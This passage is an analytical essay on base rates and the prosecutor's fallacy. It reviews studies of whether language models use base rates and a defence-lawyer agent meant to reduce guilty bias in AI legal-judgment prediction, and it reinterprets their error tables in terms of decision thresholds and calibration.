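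The match has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.01 = 100, and the correct answer depends on the other evidence:

- If there is none, the suspect starts at 1 in 10,000 and rises to about 0.01. The defence has the right number, but the match has still multiplied the odds by 100.
- If other evidence puts the suspect at 0.20, the odds rise from 0.25 to 25, a probability of 0.96.
- If the suspect starts at 0.50, the odds rise from 1 to 100, a probability of 0.99. This is the only one of the three cases in which the prosecutor's figure is correct.

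The prosecutor's fallacy has the same effect as assuming a base rate of 50 per cent. A judge who has learned from coin-toss experiments how strongly to believe an advocate makes an equivalent mistake even when no one argues for it.

Thompson and Schumann tested undergraduates on written cases. More of them erred in the prosecution's favour when the match statistic was given as a conditional probability, such as the chance that an innocent person would match, and more erred in the defence's favour when it was given as a percentage of the population. In a second experiment, the students read an argument for each error, and most failed to see the flaw in at least one. Overall, the students gave the match less weight than Bayes' rule requires, so they had difficulties beyond base-rate neglect.

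Hearing both fallacies may not help, because a judge given two opposed numbers can settle near the middle, here at 0.50, when the correct answer may be 0.96.

*Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) defends a prosecutor who only compares how well guilt and innocence explain the evidence. That comparison is valid without a prior probability of guilt, and the prosecutor's fallacy is to present it as the probability of guilt. An AI judge could likewise leave out the base rate and report only how strongly the arguments favour a claim. The developer could then combine this with a base rate that suits the application.

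### Whether language models use base rates

Tests of language models have given conflicting results. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025), Bini, Cong and colleagues adapted a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, in which people judged from a short description whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer and largely ignored how many of each were in the group. Over 100 trials per model, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time, and Claude 3 Opus never did. But only 10 per cent of Claude's answers showed the typical human mistake, and the rest were wrong in some other way, so its score of zero is poor evidence of base-rate neglect.

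By contrast, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. The engineers-and-lawyers problem is among the best known in psychology, and a model may have learned the answer without learning to use base rates elsewhere. *CogBias* also reports that both people and models do better with natural frequencies, such as "10 of 1,000 people", than with percentages. A judge's prompt could state the base rate in that form.

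In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on an example involving a social stereotype. A man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, were told that he (or she) had recently performed surgery, and estimated it again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses of that sex perform surgery. From each model's own estimates, the researchers could calculate what its second answer should have been.

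Both models came close to Bayes' rule, but this is little evidence of how they use base rates. In at least 99 per cent of runs, they estimated that no nurse performs surgery. If that is true, anyone who performs surgery must be a doctor, whatever the starting probability. The order of the questions affected the results. When Claude estimated the share of surgeons first, it gave a final probability of 1.00 in all 210 runs. Otherwise, its median was 0.95.

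In another experiment, the models answered similar questions about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated "Person X", who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1. People had given medians of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used base rates themselves. But if no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and Person X is wrong, so the low accuracy ratings are consistent with what the models said about nurses.

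The ratings still suggest that when an advocate in a debate correctly cites a base rate about a social group, a judge who finds the argument offensive may also mark it down as inaccurate.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tests a setting closer to a trial. Language models decided whether to convict over three rounds, under prosecution and defence conditions. By default, they updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but they gave too little weight to weak late evidence that contradicted stronger earlier evidence. Telling them to follow Bayes' rule did not remove all such deviations.

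None of these tests gave a model a base rate and then let assigned advocates argue about the particular case. Researchers could do so by showing a judge the same debate twice, telling it once that 10 per cent of such claims are true and once that 90 per cent are. The two verdicts should differ by 4.39 in log odds, however strong the arguments are. A judge whose verdicts differ by only 2.2 has given the base rate half the weight it should have.

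### A defence lawyer for a model judge

Models that predict criminal judgments may start with too high a probability of guilt, because they are trained on court documents that largely repeat the prosecution's account. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to correct this by assigning one copy of a model to act as the judge and another as a defence lawyer. The judge decides in turn whether the act fits the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. At each stage, the judge gives a first opinion, the lawyer argues against it, and the judge decides again. A decision for the defendant at any stage ends the case.

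Before the first stage, the model also fills in a form, or schema, naming the offender and the victim and describing the act and the state of mind. Jeong and Lee removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time, using a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

| System | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| Without the lawyer | 38.8% | 2.0% |
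| General critic instead of the lawyer | 56.4% | 2.0% |
| Without the schema | 8.0% | 62.4% |
| Without the three stages | 34.8% | 68.0% |

Removing the lawyer raised false convictions from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent but almost eliminated false acquittals. The published scores imply that half of the defendants in this test were guilty, so accuracy was 77.6 per cent with the lawyer and 79.6 per cent without. The lawyer made the judge readier to acquit both guilty and innocent defendants, but no better at telling them apart. Jeong and Lee similarly describe the lawyer as a counterweight that "shifts where the decision boundary sits".

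The schema and the three stages limited the lawyer's influence. With either one removed, the system acquitted most of the guilty. Without the three stages, it convicted a slightly larger share of the innocent (34.8 per cent) than of the guilty (32.0 per cent), so its verdicts were no better than chance.

For a judge who convicts when the probability of guilt exceeds a threshold, moving the boundary means changing that threshold. Raising it protects more innocent defendants and frees more guilty ones, while every probability stays the same. If convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the best threshold is k/(k + 1). Jeong and Lee begin with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which gives a threshold of 10/11, or 0.91.

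The base rate also affects whether the lawyer is worth having. When half of the defendants are guilty, the complete system does less harm if a false conviction is at least 1.3 times as bad as a false acquittal. When 90 per cent are guilty and the error rates stay the same, it does less harm only if a false conviction is more than 11 times as bad. At the traditional ratio of ten to one, the system without the lawyer would be slightly better.

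The verdicts can't show whether the lawyer improved the judge's calibration, because two different changes would produce the same table. The judge might assign the same probabilities of guilt as before but require a higher one to convict, which would leave its calibration unchanged. Or the lawyer's speeches might lower all of its probabilities. A drop of 1 in log odds, for example, turns 0.70 into 0.46 and a conviction into an acquittal. This drop could improve calibration if the judge had been overestimating guilt, as Jeong and Lee suspect, but would worsen it if 0.70 had been correct. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask the judge for a probability before and after each defence speech.

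Jeong and Lee credit the system with a "highly calibrated understanding of legal liability" because its mix of convictions and types of acquittal resembled the true mix. But a judge who drew verdicts at random in the right proportions would also produce a similar mix.

The evidence that the whole system helps is stronger on 3,412 real Korean cases. With Qwen again as the model, the whole system reduced false convictions from 84.5 to 16.7 per cent compared with a simpler system that had the schema and the stages but no lawyer, while false acquittals rose from 10.0 to 31.3 per cent. The sum of the two error rates fell by about half, which is more than a shift of the threshold would explain. The benefit varied greatly between models. False convictions fell only from 59.7 to 58.5 per cent with GPT-4.1 mini, and rose from 36.7 to 46.4 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B.
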